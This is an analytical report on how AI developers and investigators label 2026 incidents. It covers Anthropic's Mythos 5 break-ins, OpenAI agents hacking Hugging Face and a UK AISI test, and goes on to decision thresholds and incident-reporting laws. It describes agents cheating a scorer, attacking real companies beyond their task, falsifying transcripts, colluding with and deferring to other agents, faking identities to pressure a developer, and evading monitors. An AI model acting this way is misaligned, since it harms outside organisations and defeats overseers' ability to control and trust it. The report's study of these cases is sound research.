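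Anthropic has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, because an overly strict or lenient grader would distort both sides about equally. The main resampling result is such a comparison. Mythos 5's statements changed with the evidence but its actions did not, and it is hard to see how a badly calibrated grader could have produced that difference. The finding that the model was more willing to admit harm in private is less certain, because the effect is modest and small changes in wording often changed the model's answers.

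The company also trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than the other methods, because researchers have the most experience with them. But the mistake in July came from relying on written reasoning. The company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, and about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief.

Anthropic had only a handful of transcripts, so it built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right. A model that behaves badly because it has correctly spotted a simulation is not obviously reasoning with a bias, so these figures are better evidence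 of recklessness than of self-deception.

Nobody outside the company has published a check of the verdict. Anthropic announced in September that METR would investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have released its findings. It has published other work on Anthropic in the meantime. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's document. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that assessment, saying it could help competitors. If METR's findings on the break-ins are cut in the same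 way, readers may not be able to follow the reasons for its conclusion.

Some readers may not have noticed that the label changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article about the September assessment, said the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". That is true, since the models already had an open route to the internet. But it was the most reassuring part of the July account, and the September assessment was mostly about what the models did once they were on the internet.

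### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's first public statement called its incident "unprecedented", according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. That word described how unusual the event was, but not what the models had been thinking. The blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* pointed out that OpenAI had not released the information that would show whether the model "knew" it was doing wrong.

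OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It named four patterns of misalignment: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI used "misaligned" broadly, for actions that conflicted with the aims of the assigned task.

OpenAI also accepted that its own safeguards had failed. It had not been running its usual monitoring of models' reasoning on these tests. Its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before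 Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its headline from these missed signs. The company's technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, so OpenAI avoided the choice that Anthropic had made in July.

#### What the agents knew

The outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, looked at the agents' reasoning directly. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were taking a test of hacking skills, and most wanted to learn how its automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

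Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents understood that the attack was outside their task. Some wondered in writing whether it was ethical. One noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part or limited what they did, but ethical doubts rarely changed agents' behaviour. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, and no agent did either.

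This is clearly a knowing violation. That judgment takes less interpretation than in the Mythos 5 case, because these agents wrote down the fact that counted against them unprompted. However, the investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question. They saw no agent conclude that the attack was a permitted part of the task, but a sample that small could miss a minority who did. If one attacker in ten had thought the attack was allowed, a random sample of ten transcripts would miss them all about 35 percent of the time, and a random sample of 30 about 4 percent of the time.

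One agent in OpenAI's account is harder to classify. It reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Like Opus 4.7, it acted on permission it didn't have. But it had just worked out that the user's task did not cover the attack, and no other agent could change that. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, which may be why this one deferred so easily. Some of the 700 participants probably knew exactly what they were doing, while others went along with the group.

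#### Impossible tasks

The faulty test explains much of the pressure on the agents. Its creators estimate that the permitted method can't break into 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with impossible tasks had no honest way to succeed, and they rarely gave up.

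The agents were also mistaken about the scorer. Many had already worked out the answers by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. To get around this check, they attacked a real company, knowing that this was outside their task. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The report could truthfully call this both a mistake and a knowing violation, but a reader who saw only the first label would be badly misinformed.

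#### Falsified records

Many of the agents took an interest in changing their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained at least one false record of what an agent did or saw. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests of the technique. Several agents tried to rewrite their earlier history. The researchers found none that succeeded, but they can't rule out subtler changes that they missed.

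As far as the investigators could tell, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer and seldom thought about deceiving people. This makes the falsification less sinister than it first sounds. But it is still a problem for any developer that plans to determine intent by reading the logs, because logs altered to fool a scorer will fool an engineer just as well.

### The limits of the OpenAI inquiry

OpenAI decided what the outside investigators would examine. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from that one week. The agreed scope excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The inquiry therefore left out several questions METR had wanted answered, including how training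 had produced the behaviour. Those questions are important for distinguishing a lapse under pressure from a settled disposition.

OpenAI first gave the investigators transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, which covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It later supplied a set covering more than 90 percent. The investigators could not question the research model responsible for most of the attack, so they could not run the kind of resampling that changed Anthropic's mind. OpenAI also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had used over a hundred.

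Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that they worried a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs the company's goodwill to be invited back is less independent than one with a legal right to investigate.

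The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack, to analyse it. This weakened the investigation. They noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable. They didn't catch it lying to them, but they couldn't rule it out. If the summaries are too charitable, the agents behaved worse than the published account suggests, so that bias doesn't threaten the finding that agents knew they were out of bounds.

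*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, made a different complaint about OpenAI's own report, objecting that it contained almost none of the models' actual reasoning and treated the problem as mostly prosaic. OpenAI's accompanying blog post quotes short passages of that reasoning, but readers have to rely mainly on the outside investigators' report to judge whether the agents knew what they were doing.

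### The UK AI Security Institute, Meta and Google

AISI also had an incident, which it described mainly by what the agents did. After noticing suspicious data leaving a test system on 28 July, it reviewed 122 runs of one security exercise. In ten of them, agents had taken action against real people or organisations on the internet, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It called the behaviour "unsanctioned", which means that nobody had permitted it and implies nothing about the agents' state of mind. It also acknowledged that it had partly enabled the behaviour by deliberately switching on internet access and switching off the models' security filters. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August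 and The Indian Express in September. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* described both Meta and Anthropic as having admitted that their AI systems had "gone rogue". Anthropic had chosen a very different label in July, which shows how little control a developer has over the word that readers end up with.

Anthropic could not blame the AISI incident on a misconfigured connection, because the internet access was intentional. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, alongside a separate report by AISI. In one run, Mythos 5 had invented online identities to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty", much stronger language than it had used in July.

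The model's beliefs matter even here. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 sometimes accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it dealt with were bots or actors. A model that thinks this about a software developer may not see itself as deceiving anyone. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic also tested newer models, which behaved better, but that the two organisations disagree about why. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have realised that they were in a test.

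## Which wrong label costs more, and who pays for it?

A developer can mislabel an incident by reporting a mistake when the model knew the developer would object, or by reporting a knowing violation when the model was only confused. These two errors rarely do equal harm, so it can make sense to act on the less likely explanation.

### Acting on the less likely explanation

The morning after the overnight deletion, the company must decide whether to take expensive precautions, such as having people approve every command the agent runs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent committed a knowing violation, F the cost of a false accusation (taking the precautions against an agent that was only confused), and M the cost of a missed violation.

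If the company takes the precautions, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)F. If it treats the deletion as a mistake, its expected cost is *p*M. The precautions are cheaper on average when (1 − *p*)F is less than *p*M, which is the same as

*p* > F / (F + M).

Some legal scholars derive standards of proof this way, as the commenter on Laudan's essay did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, the threshold is 50 percent if both errors are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case.

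Suppose the company puts the chance of a knowing violation at 5 percent and F is 1. (All the figures for the overnight agent are invented.) If M is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent, so the company should act as if the violation was knowing. If M is 5, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17 percent, so the company should act as if the agent made a mistake. In both cases a mistake is 19 times as likely as a knowing violation, and the company can take the precautions while still believing that.

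F and M also depend on what the company is deciding. M includes only the harm that the precautions would prevent, so it is small if a determined agent could get round them. F is much higher for publishing an accusation than for taking away a permission, so the two decisions have different thresholds. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a developer has many options between doing nothing and withdrawing a model, such as accepting a less useful model in return for closer monitoring. Milder responses have a lower F, so the developer needs less certainty to use them.

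Doctors face the same choice when they can't be sure of a diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) found that the calculated threshold for treating tuberculosis of the lungs is a probability of about 2 to 3 percent, but most doctors say they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent.

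One possible reason is that doctors feel worse about harming a healthy patient with a treatment than about leaving a sick one untreated. In a Rwandan study, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 percent. Incident teams may have a similar instinct, since they make a false accusation themselves, but a violation they miss may never be discovered. But de Rooij and colleagues note that the calculation may leave out things doctors are right to consider.

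Some philosophers object that a high probability is not always enough for a verdict. In a standard example, a bus hits a woman in a town where one company owns 80 percent of the buses, and there is no other evidence of whose bus it was. Many people think she should not win a lawsuit against that company on this figure alone, even though 80 percent is well above the standard of proof in civil cases. The same objection applies to a label of "mistake". If 95 percent of an AI agent's past deletions were mistakes, a company could reasonably use that figure to decide how closely to watch the agent, but the figure alone would not establish that a particular deletion was a mistake.

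### When an inquiry is worth its price

The company could also investigate before it decides. Suppose that an inquiry costs 0.2, and that it correctly identifies 90 percent of knowing violations and 90 percent of mistakes. The expected cost is the price of the inquiry plus the cost of the errors it will still make:

0.2 + (0.05 × 0.1 × M) + (0.95 × 0.1 × F)

| What the company does | Expected cost if M = 5 | Expected cost if M = 50 |
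|---|---|---|
| Treats the deletion as a mistake | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| Takes the precautions | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Investigates, then follows the result | 0.32 | 0.55 |

When a missed violation would cost 50, the inquiry is the best choice if the starting probability of a violation is between about 0.7 and 12 percent. The company should treat the deletion as a mistake without investigating if the probability is lower, and go straight to the precautions if it is higher. When a missed violation would cost only 5, the range is about 6.5 to 50 percent, so the inquiry isn't worthwhile at 5 percent. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the general formulas, which doctors can use to decide whether to order a test.

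An accuracy of 90 percent may be too high an estimate, because nobody knows how often model forensics gets the answer wrong. If the inquiry were right only 70 percent of the time, its expected loss with M at 50 would be 1.24, and the company would do better to take the precautions without an inquiry. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also warns that forensics takes so much labour that a large number of false alarms would make it infeasible.

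The choices in the table are also less exclusive than they look. An inquiry can take weeks, and the agent could delete something else in the meantime. The company can restrict the agent with little disruption while it investigates, then lift the restrictions if the agent turns out to have been confused.

### Violations that look like mistakes

So far the probability has stayed at 5 percent, but the engineers will find evidence that could change it. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) shows that many legal rules amount to testing whether the evidence is strong enough to pass a threshold. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than the other.

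With the figures above and M at 50, the company should take the precautions unless the evidence favours a mistake by more than about 2.6 to 1. With M at 5, it should treat the deletion as a mistake unless the evidence favours a knowing violation by more than 3.8 to 1.

Suppose the agent's log looks innocent, with a line about "clearing out old files", and a confused agent would leave such a log 90 percent of the time. How strongly the log suggests confusion depends on how often an agent that knowingly broke the rules would leave a similar one.

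- **A clumsy violator** leaves an innocent-looking log 10 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a knowing violation falls from 5 percent to (0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9), or about 0.6 percent. The company can skip the precautions even if M is 50.
- **A skilled violator** leaves one 90 percent of the time, as often as the confused agent does. The probability becomes (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.9), which is still 5 percent. The innocent-looking log exonerates nothing, and the precautions remain the better choice.

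A serious argument against presuming error is that it makes misbehaviour easier for a misaligned model to get away with. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that a competent misaligned model will act where it has a ready innocent explanation, and a developer who presumes error will accept that explanation. The model doesn't need to plan this, because training that penalises only obvious violations favours violations that look like mistakes.

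The argument is weaker for models that make little effort to look innocent. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly that the attack was outside their task, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. But a model can produce a misleading record without trying to hide anything, as Claude Mythos 5 may have done when its talk of a simulation misled Anthropic's monitor.

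A series of incidents can be informative even when each one looks innocent. Suppose half of a confused agent's wrongful deletions would weaken oversight by chance, while all of a knowing violator's would. A violator is then 32 times as likely as a confused agent to produce five deletions in a row that weaken oversight, and seeing such a run raises the probability of a knowing violation from 5 to about 63 percent. This assumes the deletions are independent, which they wouldn't be if one badly written file misled the agent every time. The warning-shot investigators also suggest looking for patterns when single episodes are too murky, such as whether a behaviour changes with the amount of oversight. A company that closes every case as a "mistake" and discards the details can't look for such patterns.

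### The price of wrongly calling it a mistake

If the company wrongly decides that the agent was confused, it will install the cheap filter, and the agent will find a way round it. The company will also lose the benefit of the warning. According to the warning-shot post, after a proven case of deliberate misbehaviour, leaders might approve more staff and computing power for a safety team than they would have before.

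Anthropic's repairs changed along with its label. In July it planned mainly to improve the test environment, the monitoring of test runs and its checks on suppliers, though it also promised more training to address how far Mythos 5 had gone. By September it had added pre-release tests for recklessness and biased reasoning, including a faulty exercise with no permitted solution, and renewed its efforts to fix training tasks that encourage misbehaviour. The new label may not have caused these changes, since both came out of the same investigation, but Anthropic would have had less reason to make them if it had stopped at "operational failure".

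OpenAI's experience shows how expensive it can be to treat a warning as routine. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reconstruct the events from the company's own disclosures:

- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents that were probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to a test and advised that it didn't need to stop.
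- On 5 July, another alert revealed that the internal tool the agents were using as a message board had been compromised at administrator level. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- From 10 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. It shut down the research models on 23 July, but on 29 July it found one version still running.

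It isn't clear from the timeline whether anyone at OpenAI classified the early warnings as mistakes by the models. But the decision to carry on harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it, because the agents extracted files and exposed credentials there.

A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore set its threshold too high. Suppose a missed violation causes a loss of 50, of which the developer bears only a tenth and outsiders bear the rest. The developer will set M at 5 and treat the deletion as a mistake unless the probability of a knowing violation exceeds 17 percent. If it counted everyone's losses, its threshold would be 2 percent. The developer also bears most of F, through slower work and delayed products. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, says that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls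 on themselves. If courts made developers pay for the harm to outsiders, developers would set their thresholds closer to the one that counts everyone's losses.

### The price of wrongly calling it intent

A company that wrongly suspects its agent of evading oversight pays for monitoring it doesn't need and gets less useful work done. It may also leave the real fault unfixed. If the agent deleted the monitor because it was told to "remove anything that slows the service down", the next agent will get the same instruction.

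The warning-shot investigators argue that public false alarms also do harm, because sensational stories about AI make later, true cases less credible, and reasonable people already start out sceptical. They don't measure this effect, but the Hugging Face break-in certainly met with disbelief. The newsletter Platformer wrote of a big week for "AI denialism". In October, Higgins (2026) complained in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that commentators had panicked because they accepted the industry's stories about powerful agents. He argued that the agents had followed a logical path that nobody had properly blocked, and had not been "cheating" or "hacking". This goes too far, since the outside investigators had found strong evidence that agents knew the attack was not part of their task. Readers who feel misled by talk of rogue machines may reject the well-supported findings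 too.

Lawmakers can also respond to the wrong problem. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. One sponsor said that "powerful AI systems can go rogue". In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argues that a kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful, whereas OpenAI had switched off safeguards and failed to contain its own test. She would prefer independent audits of testing, security standards and clear liability for harm to outsiders. She adds that bad rules are hard to replace once everyone has adapted to them, as with cookie notices on websites.

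Her criticism of the kill switch is a little too strong. OpenAI took days to stop all the models involved even after it knew they were responsible, so being able to shut them down quickly would have helped, whatever they intended.

Even a correct finding of a knowing violation can cause overreaction if readers take it for something worse. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* distinguishes between ordinary errors, strategic misbehaviour in pursuit of a task, and lasting goals that are incompatible with human control. It places the worst current cases in the second category and warns that without clearer distinctions, policy debates risk "overreaction and inaction".

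### Does blaming the model excuse the company?

Nguyen and colleagues object to the words "rogue" and "misaligned" even when the model's conduct was alarming. They argue that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk giving the company a defence, because the incident then looks like a novel event that nobody could have foreseen. They would start from managers' decisions, such as the decision to resume the tests on 7 July. They replace the term misalignment with "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary safeguard failures for which a company can be held accountable.

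Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that talk of autonomy or intent lets the company absolve itself and makes its models look extremely powerful. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, argues that anthropomorphism shields the company's technical blunders from scrutiny and even earns the company admiration.

They are right that a company could use the label this way, but a finding about what the model knew doesn't settle who is responsible. If a man's dog has bitten people before, he is more to blame when it bites again, and the dog's intent doesn't excuse him. Similarly, if OpenAI had evidence that its agents were ignoring limits, evidence that they did so knowingly makes its decision to resume the tests look worse.

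Nguyen and colleagues also hold that a model's outputs don't reflect independent knowledge or intent. Even if they are right, investigators who looked only at management could miss an agent that removes monitors whenever it can. The company would have to change that agent as well as its permissions.

Blaming the setup can also shift responsibility from the developer to a contractor. In its July report, Anthropic named its contractor, Irregular, when explaining the open internet connection, but also promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

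### The developer's interest in the label

The developer usually chooses the first label, and it has a commercial interest in the choice. That interest doesn't always favour "mistake".

| | "Operational failure" or "mistake" | "Misaligned" or "rogue" |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The model seems sound, but the company seems careless | The model seems powerful, but possibly unsafe |
| Liability | Attention goes to the decisions of staff and contractors | Attention goes to the machine, unless the company had been warned |
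| Regulation | Lawmakers may want ordinary rules on security and testing | Lawmakers may want special rules for powerful models, which large companies can most easily afford |

Customers might prefer either story. Jake Williams, a security expert whom Klonick quotes, suspected a failure of control in OpenAI's testing lab and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. That gives OpenAI a reason to emphasise how capable its models are. Klonick thinks it did so, and that its apology "doubles as an advertisement". OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its models for defence, through a programme for trusted organisations. Klonick thinks OpenAI described a real failure in a flattering way, not that it staged the break-in.

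The word "rogue" may not have come from OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer used it in the headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), but quoted the company as calling the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, a researcher said that talk of AI "going rogue" could have been meant to blur people's ideas of what AI can do.

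Anthropic chose the more modest label nine days later, and critics accused it of marketing too. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* found it "tough not to be cynical" about a report that compared Claude favourably with OpenAI's models and that pointed out that the newest model had stopped by itself. Critics made this accusation against both labels, so it is poor evidence on its own that either was dishonest.

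#### Is the alarm a sales pitch?

By September the suspicion had spread from single incidents to the companies' general warnings about AI. In *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, Hussain (2026) reported on an investigation claiming that OpenAI and Anthropic had hyped such scares while arguing for rules that only the largest companies could afford. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) lists other possible gains, including political influence before the midterm elections and money from the companies' expected stock market listings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms such as military uses of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

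Alexander (2026) rejects these theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Some people have also given up a great deal of money to leave AI companies and warn about the technology. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed.

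This is a good reply to the claim that companies invented the danger to sell products, but it doesn't show that they describe particular incidents fairly. An executive who sincerely fears AI can still choose the most flattering of the accurate words for an incident.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

Regulators have given developers another reason to think about their wording. On 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the demands but would not comment further.

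The FTC considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, as the law firm Reed Smith explains. By that standard, the agency could act against a developer that wrongly assured customers an incident had nothing to do with the model, or that advertised a model as safe after finding that the model had knowingly broken rules. Nobody outside the agency knows whether it is interested in incident labels.

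The threat of an inquiry makes a false label riskier, but it also discourages developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic searched its old test runs in July and found break-ins that neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed, so it could probably have avoided the publicity by not searching. A developer that expects a 50-page demand after each disclosure has a reason to search less thoroughly next time, unless regulators treat incidents that a company hid or never looked for more harshly than those it reported.

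## How do laws and incident databases record intent?

California and the European Union already require developers of powerful models to report serious incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. Most of these rules depend on the harm an incident caused, so a developer can't avoid them by calling the incident a mistake. The main exception is an American clause about models that deceive their developers.

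### California and New York

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this leads to death or injury.
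- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

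Only the deception clause applies before anyone has suffered harm. It depends on the model's conduct, and arguably on its purpose, because the model must deceive "to subvert" something. SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques". If the overnight agent mistook the monitor for clutter and deleted it, the agent weakened the company's monitoring without deceiving anybody, so the company would have nothing to report. If the agent deleted the monitor to escape it and falsely wrote that it was "clearing out old files", the clause might apply, though the company could still argue that the deletion didn't increase catastrophic risk. So presuming error can put an incident outside the clause before anyone is hurt, when a warning would be most useful.

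The 2026 break-ins show how narrow the clause is. Nobody was hurt in Anthropic's incidents, and the company found no attempt at concealment, so SB 53 probably did not require a report under either of its labels. OpenAI's case is closer to reportable, because some agents falsified their transcripts to fool an automatic scorer. The test measured hacking skills and wasn't designed to provoke deception, so the exclusion for tests that are probably wouldn't apply. But lawyers could dispute whether a scorer is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

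SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk may also depend on state of mind. It includes a model acting, without meaningful human oversight, in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Those crimes usually require a particular state of mind, and SB 53 doesn't specify which one to assume the human had. If an agent moved a billion dollars into the wrong account because it had misread a file, its developer could argue that a person who made the same mistake would not have committed theft. Cyberattacks are on the same list, but the comparison with a human doesn't apply to them.

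A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form has fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, but none for the cause. A developer that later learns more "may" amend its report but doesn't have to, so a company that in good faith attributed an incident to the model's confusion and then found deception could leave the original report in place.

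SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects an honest first label that turns out to be wrong. It would give less protection to a developer that repeated the label after its own experiments had contradicted it. Most readers will have to rely on the developer's account, because the state's public records law doesn't cover developers' incident reports. The state will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

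New York's RAISE Act copies California's four kinds of incident almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), but its deadline is much shorter. Under *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026), a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning facts that would support a "reasonable belief" that one has. This makes it harder to delay a report by presuming error. A developer in California could say that it discovered the deception only after weeks of investigation, but in New York the 72 hours begin once the developer sees a sufficiently suspicious log, whatever it has concluded about it.

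New York's reporting requirement was originally broader. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version in which a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested could be a reportable incident if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The overnight deletion would count as autonomous action that no user had requested, whether or not it was a mistake. The governor negotiated an amendment and signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's but gave more weight to the developer's view of what the model was doing.

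### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The details are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The Commission presents the code as a practical way to comply with the Act, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

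The code sets reporting deadlines by the kind of harm. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They must also report if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model was involved. None of these requirements depends on the model's knowledge, so companies must report a qualifying event even if they call it an error.

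The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model and the available evidence, but it doesn't have to give the root cause. If the company doesn't know something yet, it says so in the report. It then updates the report at least every four weeks and submits a final version, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Under this timetable, a developer doesn't need to choose a label early. Anthropic had found three break-ins by 24 July. If they counted as serious breaches under the code and the reporting period began that day, the first report was due on 29 July, one day before the company published its "operational failure" label. That report could have left the cause open, and the revisions of 31 August and 9 September could have gone into an update due by 23 September.

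The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also defines deception mainly by its effect, as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". By that standard, an agent whose logs regularly mislead engineers is deceiving them even if the agent itself is confused. The definition is meant to help companies assess risks and doesn't trigger a report. But if SB 53 used this definition, a developer could no longer avoid the deception clause just by arguing that its model had meant no harm.

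Separate rules cover high-risk systems, such as AI used as a safety component in a product. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives their providers between two and 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm, and allows an incomplete first report. Providers must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, so a company could not retrain the agent after the deletion without telling them first. However, the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for the rest.

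| Rule | What triggers a report | First deadline | Could "it was an error" take the event out of scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, harm clauses | Outcome, sometimes with conduct | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Rarely |
| California, deception clause | Conduct, and arguably purpose | The same | Yes |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | The same as California |
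| EU code for general-purpose models | Outcome, including cyberattacks | 2 to 15 days | No |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Outcome | 2 to 15 days | No |

The European Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a field for marking a report as initial, follow-up or final. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal suggests that the template for general-purpose models needs a clear field of this kind. Without one, a regulator could mistake a first guess for a conclusion. The firm adds that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

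### What the databases record

Researchers also collect AI risks and incidents in public databases, some of which have a field for intent. *The AI risk repository* (2024), from a group at MIT, sorts risks by entity (whether a human or an AI causes the harm), timing (before or after deployment) and intent. A risk is intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. The repository compiles risks described in other documents, so these labels record how an author presented a risk, not what investigators found in a real case.

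If investigators used the same field for incidents, an agent that deleted the monitor for speed, expecting the recording to stop, would count as intentional, even though it did not intend to stop the recording under Ward and colleagues' definition. The reckless agent is harder to code because it thought the program might be a safeguard but didn't exactly expect to harm anything. The repository has a third value, "other", for descriptions that don't make the intent clear. If coders put the reckless agent there, nobody could later separate cases of recklessness from cases with missing evidence. The researchers could not code 136 of their 1,725 risks because the descriptions contained too little information.

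The AI Incident Database collects real events, mostly from news stories, and several groups have added their own classifications. An early one, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, labels each incident "accidental", "intentional" or "unclear", but doesn't separate the model's intent from that of the developer or an attacker. Another classification covers technical causes and separates known causes from potential ones, which handles uncertainty better, but the causes it lists can still be vague. Ezell and colleagues mention a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, for which the recorded cause is "distributional bias". With more information, investigators might have been able to tell whether the people who rated the chatbot's answers had received bad instructions.

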